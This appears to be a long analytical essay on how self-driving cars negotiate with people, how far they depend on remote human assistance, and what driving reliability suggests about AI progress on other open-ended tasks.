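The car had detected the family and avoided hitting them. But when it slowed, it seemed to be offering to let them cross. It didn't respond when the adults declined, and it withdrew the offer just as they accepted.

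The study can't show how often this happens, because people are more likely to upload a strange trip than a dull one. The software is also now several years old. But Brown found similar problems when he later filmed self-driving cars in the United States. At four-way stops, the cars were slow to go, then sometimes started at the same moment as another car and stopped again, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a car stops because its software is uncertain, people still take the stop as a signal and respond to it.

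### A car that always gives way

Caution creates another problem if people learn to count on it. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In the version below, a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing together. The figures are invented and show how many seconds each loses, with a collision or frightening near miss counted as 100.

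| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 2, car 2 | Pedestrian 4, car 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian 0, car 4 | Pedestrian 100, car 100 |

If the car always waits, the pedestrian loses two seconds by waiting and nothing by stepping out, so the pedestrian should always step out. The car then loses four seconds to every pedestrian it meets and may hardly move on a busy street. If the car instead drives on in 3 per cent of encounters, the pedestrian loses an average of three seconds by stepping out and about two by waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice.

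Human drivers unintentionally pose a small threat to pedestrians because some of them are drunk or distracted. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes an imagined city in 2050 where driverless cars have removed that threat. Pedestrians cross wherever they like and children play basketball in the street, so the cars are stuck.

No company could program its cars to run into people occasionally. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, suggest that a car might not need to, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close. They tested a very slow car that either kept going or slowed down, with probabilities taken from a repeated version of chicken. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. Volunteers became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts, and they won 57 per cent of the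 contested encounters.

The model fitted best if the volunteers valued avoiding a "crash" at only three seconds of their time. That is far too low for a real collision, but they knew that the car was slow and that an operator on board could stop it. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this protection, which is the behaviour Millard-Ball expected.

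### Do people take advantage?

The best evidence from real roads concerns drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's public recordings to compare 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. Drivers left a median gap of 7.6 metres in front of Waymos and 9.6 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained in comparisons of cases at similar speeds.

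This might be exploitation, or drivers might reasonably trust a Waymo to brake smoothly. Waymo's cars also keep longer following distances, which changes the opportunities for cutting in. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under five metres, were less common in front of Waymos (9 per cent against 14). The driver cutting in was typically going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap would at first have grown. The study is decent evidence that people treat Waymos differently, but weaker evidence that they exploit them.

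A simulator study offers more control. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, had 50 drivers meet three kinds of automated car at a junction. These are the results, calculated from the paper's counts, for trials in which the automated car had the right of way:

| How the automated car behaved | Trials in which the human driver went first |
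|---|---|
| Always yielded | 72% |
| Imitated human drivers | 45% |
| Never yielded | 4% |

Some of the 72 per cent probably went only because the other car had stopped for them. Even so, a car that always yields gives up its turn far more often than one that imitates people.

People can also immobilize a driverless car. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd in San Francisco that cheered as men climbed on a Waymo, while three of the cars stood still. A human driver might have been stuck too, but people would have been less likely to climb on an occupied taxi.

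None of this amounts to Millard-Ball's gridlock, which he expected only once driverless cars were the norm. His argument also assumes that the cars reliably yield, which Waymo's don't. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in one week. Waymo replied that its cars consider signs of a pedestrian's intent, such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars alongside don't, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*

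### Driving more assertively

By late 2025 Waymo was making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said this was necessary in a city as busy as San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive (Bindley 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a person would.

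The change also had less welcome results. Police near San Francisco stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and one startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. But the change doesn't seem to have made the cars dangerous to pedestrians, since Waymo's injury crashes with them were still far below its human benchmark in June 2026.

### Predicting people together

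To be assertive safely, a car has to predict road users well, and predict them together. On the narrow street, software that considers the car and the van separately might give each a 50 per cent chance of going. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that both go and meet in the middle, so the sensible plan would be to stop. But each driver is watching the other, so the chance of both going might be 2 per cent. A joint prediction can account for this because it gives a probability to each combination of moves.

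The prediction also depends on what the car itself does, since the van may wait if the car edges forward. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes planners that account for this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. It reports that researchers increasingly combine such methods with machine learning, because real drivers vary and don't calculate equilibria.

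To respond to a gesture, a car has to detect a raised arm, recognize the signal, work out whom it is for, and judge whether the person has the authority to overrule a traffic light. Waymo uses a vision-language model to help with this, but its record is poor enough that it recalled its cars on 20 November 2026 for another software update. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person was directing traffic.

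### Mobileye's planned social layer

In January 2026 Shashua told Mobileye's investors that the company was developing a layer of software to interpret social situations. In the training method, called Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI), simulated cars, pedestrians and buses share real road layouts. The driving software learns by trial and error how its actions affect the others and how their reactions then affect it. Mobileye says it can generate billions of hours of such driving overnight.

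In the car, a "Fast Think" layer steers and brakes, making decisions dozens of times a second. A "Slow Think" layer, based on a vision-language model, interprets the scene and changes the car's priorities, perhaps by making it more willing to yield. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an officer who blocks a lane and signals the car to wait. The fast layer can avoid hitting the officer, but the slow layer has to recognize the signal as an instruction.

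Shashua said the slow layer isn't critical to safety. That may be true of courtesy at a school gate, but it is doubtful when an officer is giving instructions. If the slow layer misses an instruction, the fast layer may find a clear path round the officer and take it, much as the Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass the patrol cars.

Training simulated road users on each other also has a limit. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested software trained this way, with no reward for how it treated pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the software gave way 85 per cent of the time, but usually by driving across the crosswalk behind them. It stopped in only 14 per cent of these cases. When a pedestrian was waiting to cross, it stopped 39 per cent of the time. The software had largely learned to avoid people, but not the rule that a car stops for them at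 a crosswalk. Engineers would have to add that rule or teach it from human driving.

### Police, firefighters and ambulances

These weaknesses have caused the most official concern at emergency scenes. In March 2026, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a statement that responders had prepared for such a scenario and resolved it quickly, without a significant effect on patient care. San Antonio had already trained its police and fire departments to deal with unresponsive cars, while Dallas was still working out its procedures.

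That same month, officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators in a private meeting that the cars were getting worse. WIRED obtained a recording, and its article *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes one official describing "backsliding" on things that had improved. The officials complained that crews had to spend time during emergencies dealing with cars that had frozen or gotten stuck.

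The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of interference. CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026) lists cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances or firefighters, and failing to respond properly to flashing lights and flares. The letter addressed the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says Waymo was clearly the target.

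States have also responded. Texas will require operators to have emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalize a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026), which is a long delay when someone needs an ambulance.

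There seems to be no public count of how many emergency scenes driverless cars pass without trouble, so nobody can compare their failure rate with that of human drivers, who also block ambulances. "Getting worse" could partly reflect a growing fleet that meets more emergencies. But the complaints come from people who deal with both kinds of driver, and they describe a specific weakness. In most situations a confused car can stop and do little harm, but at a fire a stopped car may get in the crew's way, and a firefighter can't direct it by shouting and waving unless its software understands those signals.

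### Other minds or learned customs

A driver could handle people by reasoning about what they believe and want, or by knowing a limited set of customs. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) presents a relevant test, in which software reads a text description of a scene and must judge, from movement alone, whether another car will yield, whether a pedestrian is really crossing, or whether a driver will make room for a merge. Six language models had average success rates of 47 to 68 per cent. A short set of hand-written rules, such as creeping forward to see how the other car reacts, succeeded in at least 89 per cent of runs in every scenario.

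The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which are well behind the best available now, so the test is weak evidence of what language models can do. The success of the rules is more informative, because they contain only advice about which movements to trust, with no theory of other minds. But Kumar knew the scenarios when writing the rules, and each scenario had just two possible intentions to tell apart.

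In a harder version, the other car first appeared to yield and then kept coming. One model's success rate fell from 90 to 40 per cent, while Gemini's stayed near 100, apparently because it waited until the other car had committed. A driver can handle even this kind of deception with a simple rule, which is to trust a stop more than a slowdown.

A limited set of customs, good joint prediction and quick timing are therefore probably enough for everyday negotiation. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections supports this. Customs are not enough when somebody improvises. A car could learn the ordinary wave that the family at the kerb used, but a bystander at a crash might point at a leaking fuel tank and then at a side street. To understand that, a driver has to work out what the bystander knows and wants, which takes more than a list of gestures but still much less than general intelligence.

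Self-driving cars can also learn bad customs from people. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research finding that Black pedestrians wait about 30 per cent longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. A car that faithfully imitated those drivers would also make Black pedestrians wait longer.

### Customs in other countries

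A self-driving service that expands to another country has to relearn many driving customs. American drivers deal with four-way stops, while Europeans more often deal with roundabouts. When an ambulance approaches, Americans generally pull over to the right, but on a German autobahn drivers move to both sides and leave a corridor between the lanes. A car in the left lane that pulled to the right there could block the ambulance.

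Some signals have several meanings. British drivers often flash their headlights to let somebody through, but elsewhere a flash can be a warning to keep out of the way. One rider in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) mentioned flashing to say thank you, and complained that robotaxis often failed to recognize such conventions. A foreign driver can usually tell what a flash means by noticing whether the flashing car is slowing down.

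The right amount of assertiveness also varies from city to city. In *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, Templeton observes that developers instinctively make their cars timid, and that a timid driver can't get anywhere in some cities. A car tuned for Phoenix might get stuck at a junction in Bangkok.

Companies can record local drivers and retrain their software, so none of this rules out expansion. A human visitor often picks up a local custom after seeing a few drivers follow it, because the visitor can guess its purpose. If a car needs thousands of local examples of each custom, it is probably learning the customs without understanding the people who follow them.

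## How much driverless cars depend on remote human help

When a driverless car's software can't work out what a police officer or a road crew wants, it can send a query to a remote worker. If these workers supply the judgement whenever a situation is unusual, they deserve part of the credit for Waymo's safety record.

Marcus made this objection in 2023 in *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, calling such driving "basically just driver assist, but with the assistant outside the car". Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research until 2022, made a similar point in an October 2025 interview, which strangecosmos quotes in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Karpathy said companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removing them, but he also said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

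Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and six other companies disclosed more about their arrangements for remote human help in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March.

### What happens when the software asks for help

The details vary, but the letters describe much the same sequence:

1. The software meets an ambiguous scene, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl first. Waymo's software may ask even when it could confidently proceed.
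2. A free worker picks up the request. At Waymo this person hasn't been watching the car and must hold a certificate for that type of question.
3. The worker looks at the scene. Motional's staff get the outside cameras and sensors, along with the car's proposed plan. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up.
4. The worker answers. The answer may be a yes or no, approval of the car's plan, or a suggested path round an obstacle.
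5. The software checks the answer against the current scene, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one Waymo video, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Waymo says the exchange takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

All seven companies say their software keeps control during ordinary assistance. But the software's checks protect mainly against collisions and may not catch a false statement about what a scene means, such as the wrong answer a worker in Michigan gave about the school bus in Austin. In its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Markey's office asks whether that worker held an American driving licence. Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold local licences, but a worker in Michigan probably had an American one, so the lack of one is an unlikely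 explanation for the error.

### Remote driving and staff sent to the car

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a distant person steers and brakes over a mobile connection, so delay matters much more. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

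Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. It moves the car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and as of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

If remote help fails, a company can send someone to the car. Motional's car stays stopped until field staff arrive. They might drive it away, which is more clearly a human taking over than answering remotely is. But sending staff takes far longer than remote help and does not help the car make decisions in traffic.

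### What the companies have disclosed

Cruise was the company most open about its use of remote help, shortly after it stopped driverless operations in 2023. Its cars requested help every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. In many of those sessions, the car resolved the problem itself before a person had looked at it.

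| Company and date | Remote staff | Cars per person | How often staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | No total given | 15 to 20 | A session every 4 to 5 miles |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 on duty worldwide | About 43, from its fleet size | Withheld |
| Aurora, February 2026 | Two American sites, no total | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Two American sites, no total | Withheld | Withheld |
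| Motional, March 2026 | One American site, no total | Not given | Withheld |
| May Mobility, March 2026 | A "relatively small number" at one site | Withheld | Withheld |

Zoox and Nuro also declined to give a rate. Waymo said its requests per mile had fallen materially, but it withheld the rate and the share of requests that change a car's plan as trade secrets. It also called its ratio of staff to cars confidential, though it disclosed in the same letter that it had about 70 staff and more than 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that on 31 March Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate.

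Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent by March 2026. If other requests were as common as before, the total fell by almost nine-tenths. But the share could also have shrunk because other requests became more common, so the figures are mainly evidence that the kind of help requested changed.

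Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by the certification organization TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's staff were assisting the cars remotely, not driving them. The audit is useful evidence about who controls the car, but it doesn't show how often the car needs help.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of staff a company needs depends on how far its cars drive, how often they ask and how long each answer takes:

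$$N = \frac{M\,r\,t}{60\,u}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people on duty, $M$ is the number of miles the fleet drives per hour, $r$ is the number of requests per mile that reach a person, $t$ is the minutes of work each request takes, and $u$ is the share of their time that staff spend answering requests.

In February Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour. The table is based on the assumption that staff are busy 70 per cent of the time, and on invented request rates and handling times.

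| Requests that reach a person | Work on each | People busy on average | People needed on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 miles | 15 seconds | 50 | 71 |
| One every 10 miles | 75 seconds | 50 | 71 |
| One every 40 miles | 5 minutes | 50 | 71 |
| One every 100 miles | 30 seconds | 2 | 3 |

The first three rows all match Waymo's staff of about 70, although cars in the first row request help 20 times as often as those in the third. If requests reached a person as rarely as in the last row, three people could do the work. Waymo's larger staff therefore suggests that such requests are more common, but only weakly, because Waymo needs spare staff for busy periods, and its staff also deal with collisions and check whether cars are clean.

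The staff numbers put a firm upper limit on human attention. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of labour a week, or at most 10.6 seconds per mile over four million miles. That is too little time for them to drive or watch all 3,000 cars continuously.

Like the defenders, the website Human Progress concludes that Waymo's software must handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. It contrasts Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. The conclusion is right about ordinary driving, but the staff numbers don't show that Waymo depends on people less than Cruise did. If Waymo's cars average 12 mph, staff could be helping them up to 3.5 per cent of the time, which is within Cruise's range. The true figure is presumably lower, since the staff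 aren't always busy.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage was an unplanned test of what happens when many driverless cars request remote help at once.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Traffic lights began failing at noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until somebody answered. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

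Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) appears to count stops rather than cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Some of the stops were caused by congestion or other drivers, so the total overstates how often a car was held up for lack of an answer.

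The consequences were still serious. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and first responders moved two more. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

An invented example shows how such a backlog can start. Suppose the cars normally send staff 200 requests a minute, and each takes 15 seconds to answer. Seventy staff can answer 280 a minute. If 500 cars at dark junctions each send one extra request every five minutes, the total rises to 300 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits more than a minute before anyone sees it. Cars in other cities may also wait longer, because Waymo's staff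 answer requests from a general pool.

The queue for remote help can get worse when cars block each other. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were doing this that night, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Answering each car separately is a poor way to do that. A mobile network failure would also cut off help, however many staff were on duty. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out some mobile networks too.

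Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account that the confirmation checks came from a cautious rule dating from its early service. But Waymo had chosen to make some crossings depend on a human answer, so the software and the staffing were part of one system.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. Marking the area gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. If a person decides when to mark it, that one decision replaces hundreds of smaller human judgements. This would do little in an emergency that nobody had prepared a label for.

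### Is general intelligence still in the loop?

Critics infer from this that robotaxis haven't shown narrow AI to be enough. The remote workers have general intelligence, and the software requests their help in exactly the situations where sceptics said a car would need it. The argument is strongest for Waymo's Event Response Team, its most experienced remote staff, who talk to police and passengers after a collision and arrange towing. A taxi driver would do these things too, and they can require almost any kind of everyday understanding.

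Many other requests require much less general intelligence. A worker hardly uses it to confirm that a traffic light is dark, and a better detector could do the same task. Motional's obstacle requests fell, which suggests that engineers can automate at least some of this work. So a request doesn't necessarily require a person just because one answered it.

Defenders say that remote help is rare, but this is unproven while the companies withhold their rates. They also say it is too slow to matter for safety in the moment, which is much better supported. A car at 25 mph travels about 34 metres in three seconds, so a remote worker can't tell it to brake in time for a child who has just run out. Waymo says its requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions. The power cut is consistent with this, since the reported harm from delayed answers was blocked streets.

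Remote help can still affect safety, though less immediately. A remote worker may keep a car out of a closed road where it would later have endangered a crew. Waymo's 2026 fix for freeway driving also gave remote staff more ways to help in roadworks.

The critics' inference is therefore weak against the claim that a narrow system can crash less often than people do in chosen cities. It is stronger against the claim that a car can avoid mistakes no competent person would make, because remote staff may be preventing an unknown number of those mistakes. It also matters to whether a car can drive anywhere, since a car that relies on remote staff for answers needs a phone signal to get them.

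### The figure that would settle it

A count of requests alone wouldn't show how much driverless cars depend on remote human help. It could overstate their dependence, because it would include requests the car resolved itself and checks it didn't need. A low count could also understate their dependence. If a car meets an odd situation once every 10,000 miles and a person resolves every one, requests are very rare, but the car relies on people for all the judgement in those situations.

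The most useful figure would be how often, per million miles, a remote helper's answer stopped a car from doing something unsafe or illegal. To calculate it, a company would record what the software would have done without the answer, then simulate that choice. The company should also report how many unusual situations the cars handled without help, so that outsiders could compare the two figures.

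Some of the data must already exist. Motional's cars send a proposed plan when they request help, and Waymo logs every interaction between its staff and its cars. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, so even one correction every 10,000 miles would give the company 400 cases a week to study.

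## What driving implies for other open-ended tasks

Self-driving cars came years later than many people expected, but AI's results in mathematics in late 2026 make it hard to conclude from that delay alone that AI in general will be slow. That has been the usual conclusion, because forecasters often treat self-driving cars as a guide to how AI will do at other tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance.

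### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, argued in May 2019 that slow progress on driving meant human-level AI was far away:

1. An AI with all of a person's abilities could drive a car anywhere a person can.
2. So cars that drive anywhere must arrive no later than such an AI.
3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years.
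4. So human-level AI is at least that far off.

This is the converse of the claim that driving needs general intelligence. Brooks wrote that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level intelligence, and called driving "a very low bound" on that level of intelligence. When a reader, thinking he agreed with Brooks, wrote that a lack of general AI was holding the cars back, Brooks replied that he hadn't said that.

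The second step is sound if "human-level" includes driving, but the third is weaker. A commenter quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of phasing in. Brooks insisted Urmson meant that cars able to drive anywhere were 30 to 50 years away, but the quotations read more like an estimate of how long people would take to adopt the technology. Waymo did open a small driverless service the following year.

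There is also a gap between the second and third steps. Urmson estimated how long engineers working directly on driving would take. If somebody first built a general AI by another route, it could learn to drive or do the remaining engineering, so general AI and self-driving would arrive at about the same time. The second step would still be true, but Urmson's estimate would no longer be a lower bound on when either arrives.

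### Theorems before freeways

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a hard puzzle (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November, news came that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the same period, on 11 November, California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways.

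None of this contradicts Brooks's second step. A system that proves famous theorems but can't cope with a traffic break still lacks something most adults have, so he can fairly say that human-level AI hasn't arrived. But he also applied the argument to how soon AI could threaten humanity, and it can't settle that question because it only sets the earliest date by which AI could have the full set of human abilities. An AI might transform research or do great harm well before then. Driving also no longer looks like a very low bound, since AI still couldn't drive everywhere a teenager can when it reached results that no mathematician had.

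Part of the explanation is that mathematics forgives failure. A bad attempt at a proof costs some computing time, and a checker can pick out the one good attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, then over $n$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{no failures}) = p^n$$

A model with a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding it within 500 attempts. A car that handles 99.9 per cent of odd situations has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake. Driving therefore looks like the unsolved task, even though the car is far more reliable on each attempt than the model.

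### Once and every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try, and solved at least one variant in every group. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

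If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Engineers can find consistent failures by testing, then fix or exclude them. An intermittent fault is more dangerous in a car because it may not appear until the car is on the street.

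These figures would exaggerate the problem if applied to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, scoring 90.8 per cent on the quarter of the questions they tried, with one attempt each and no calculator. Nobody has tested whether they would get 16 right in a row.

Misperceiving an image caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which is the more worrying result for cars and robots. Extra reasoning does little to fix this. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its 16-in-a-row score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones.

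*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models used tools to carry out tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. That study dates from February, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that reliability can now rise quickly too. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on 16 in a row, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7 per cent.

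### The march of nines

Karpathy had a perfect trip round Palo Alto in a Waymo in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but it took years more. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in such fields is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time is the first nine, 99 per cent is the second, and every further nine takes about the same amount of work.

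Dolgov's rule of thumb at Waymo implies much more work, because each nine takes ten times as much as the last. The table shows what each rule implies, with the work for the first nine counted as one unit. The third column counts each mile as one attempt and uses the four million miles that Waymo's cars drive in a week.

| Success rate | Failures | Failures in a week | Total work, Karpathy | Total work, Dolgov |
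|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 400,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 4 | 1,111 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 5 | 11,111 |

The table shows why demonstrations mislead people. At a success rate of 99 per cent per mile, a five-mile ride goes perfectly about 95 per cent of the time, although by Karpathy's rule most of the work is still to come. Even the rate in the last row falls short of the standard Patel mentioned, one human mistake every 400,000 miles, which is a success rate of 99.99975 per cent per mile.

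Neither rule comes from measurement. Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there, and he didn't say what the percentages measured. A company also couldn't expect to keep the work per nine constant just by collecting data. In the earlier example of a fleet's log of odd events, cutting the chance of meeting something new to a tenth of its previous value took 100 times as many miles, even with the lighter tail. To keep the work constant, engineers would have to find a better method for each nine, such as simulation or a targeted search for failures. Karpathy's rule is probably best taken as a description of what a good team has managed.

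Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and enough common sense to understand somebody waving a car down the road, and that new models already have a good deal of both. Automating another job might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city than starting again. Karpathy doubted that the models provide so much without further work, because they still have many gaps. The driving models that describe a closed lane and then hold their speed are evidence for his doubt, but also for Patel's view that the knowledge itself is now easy to get.

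### Bets and trend lines

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet in 2016 that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He gave this a 60 per cent chance, and he lost the bet. In *Self-driving car bets*, he wrote that 30 to 40 per cent would have been a better estimate. His new guess was that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a service by around the start of 2026. Waymo had 13 operating areas by November 2026, so his second guess was probably out by less than a year.

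Christiano's losses made him expect powerful AI somewhat later, but he still gave at least a 30 per cent chance of drastic change within ten years. He didn't go lower because people working on self-driving cars had mostly told him his odds for driving were too high, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30 per cent for general AI was too low. That's a fair reason, but people who build a technology can misjudge it in either direction, and Urmson and Musk both misjudged driving.

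The wording of a forecast can matter as much as the forecaster's judgement. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. They were not, but Zoox opened its service there less than 16 months later. By contrast, the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have bet $10,000 on whether people in major cities will be able to ride in Level 5 cars by 1 January 2030. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, on Atwood's blog codinghorror, requires the cars to drive in all conditions short of a disaster or emergency, so restricted robotaxi services would not win the bet for Carmack, however many there were.

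METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares rates of progress directly. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. For driving, METR used reports of how far Tesla's supervised system went before the driver took over. If takeovers come at a constant rate, every $k$ minutes on average, the chance of driving for $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-t/k}$. Setting this to one half gives the horizon:

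$$e^{-t/k} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = k\ln 2$$

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. In mathematics, science questions and software, horizons doubled every two to six months. A tenfold gain, one of Karpathy's nines, takes about 3.3 doublings. That is five and a half years at Tesla's rate and 7 to 20 months at the other rates.

The Tesla figure needs a lot of caution. It comes from volunteers, who may turn the system on only where they expect it to work. METR had no usable data for Waymo but thinks it is probably far ahead. The comparison also uses a 50 per cent success rate, which no one would accept in a car. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons for 80 per cent success were about a fifth as long as those for 50 per cent. If the failure rate is constant, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent could be 99.9 per cent reliable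 for only about five seconds. Fast progress on the 50 per cent measure is therefore weak evidence of when a system will be safe to leave alone.

### Which features helped and which got in the way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares driving with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself. In both cases, better software produced better data, which in turn produced better software. This took hours for AlphaZero but two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much a company could expand its driving after each improvement. The paper applies this reasoning only to tasks where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult, so the new theorems aren't evidence against it.

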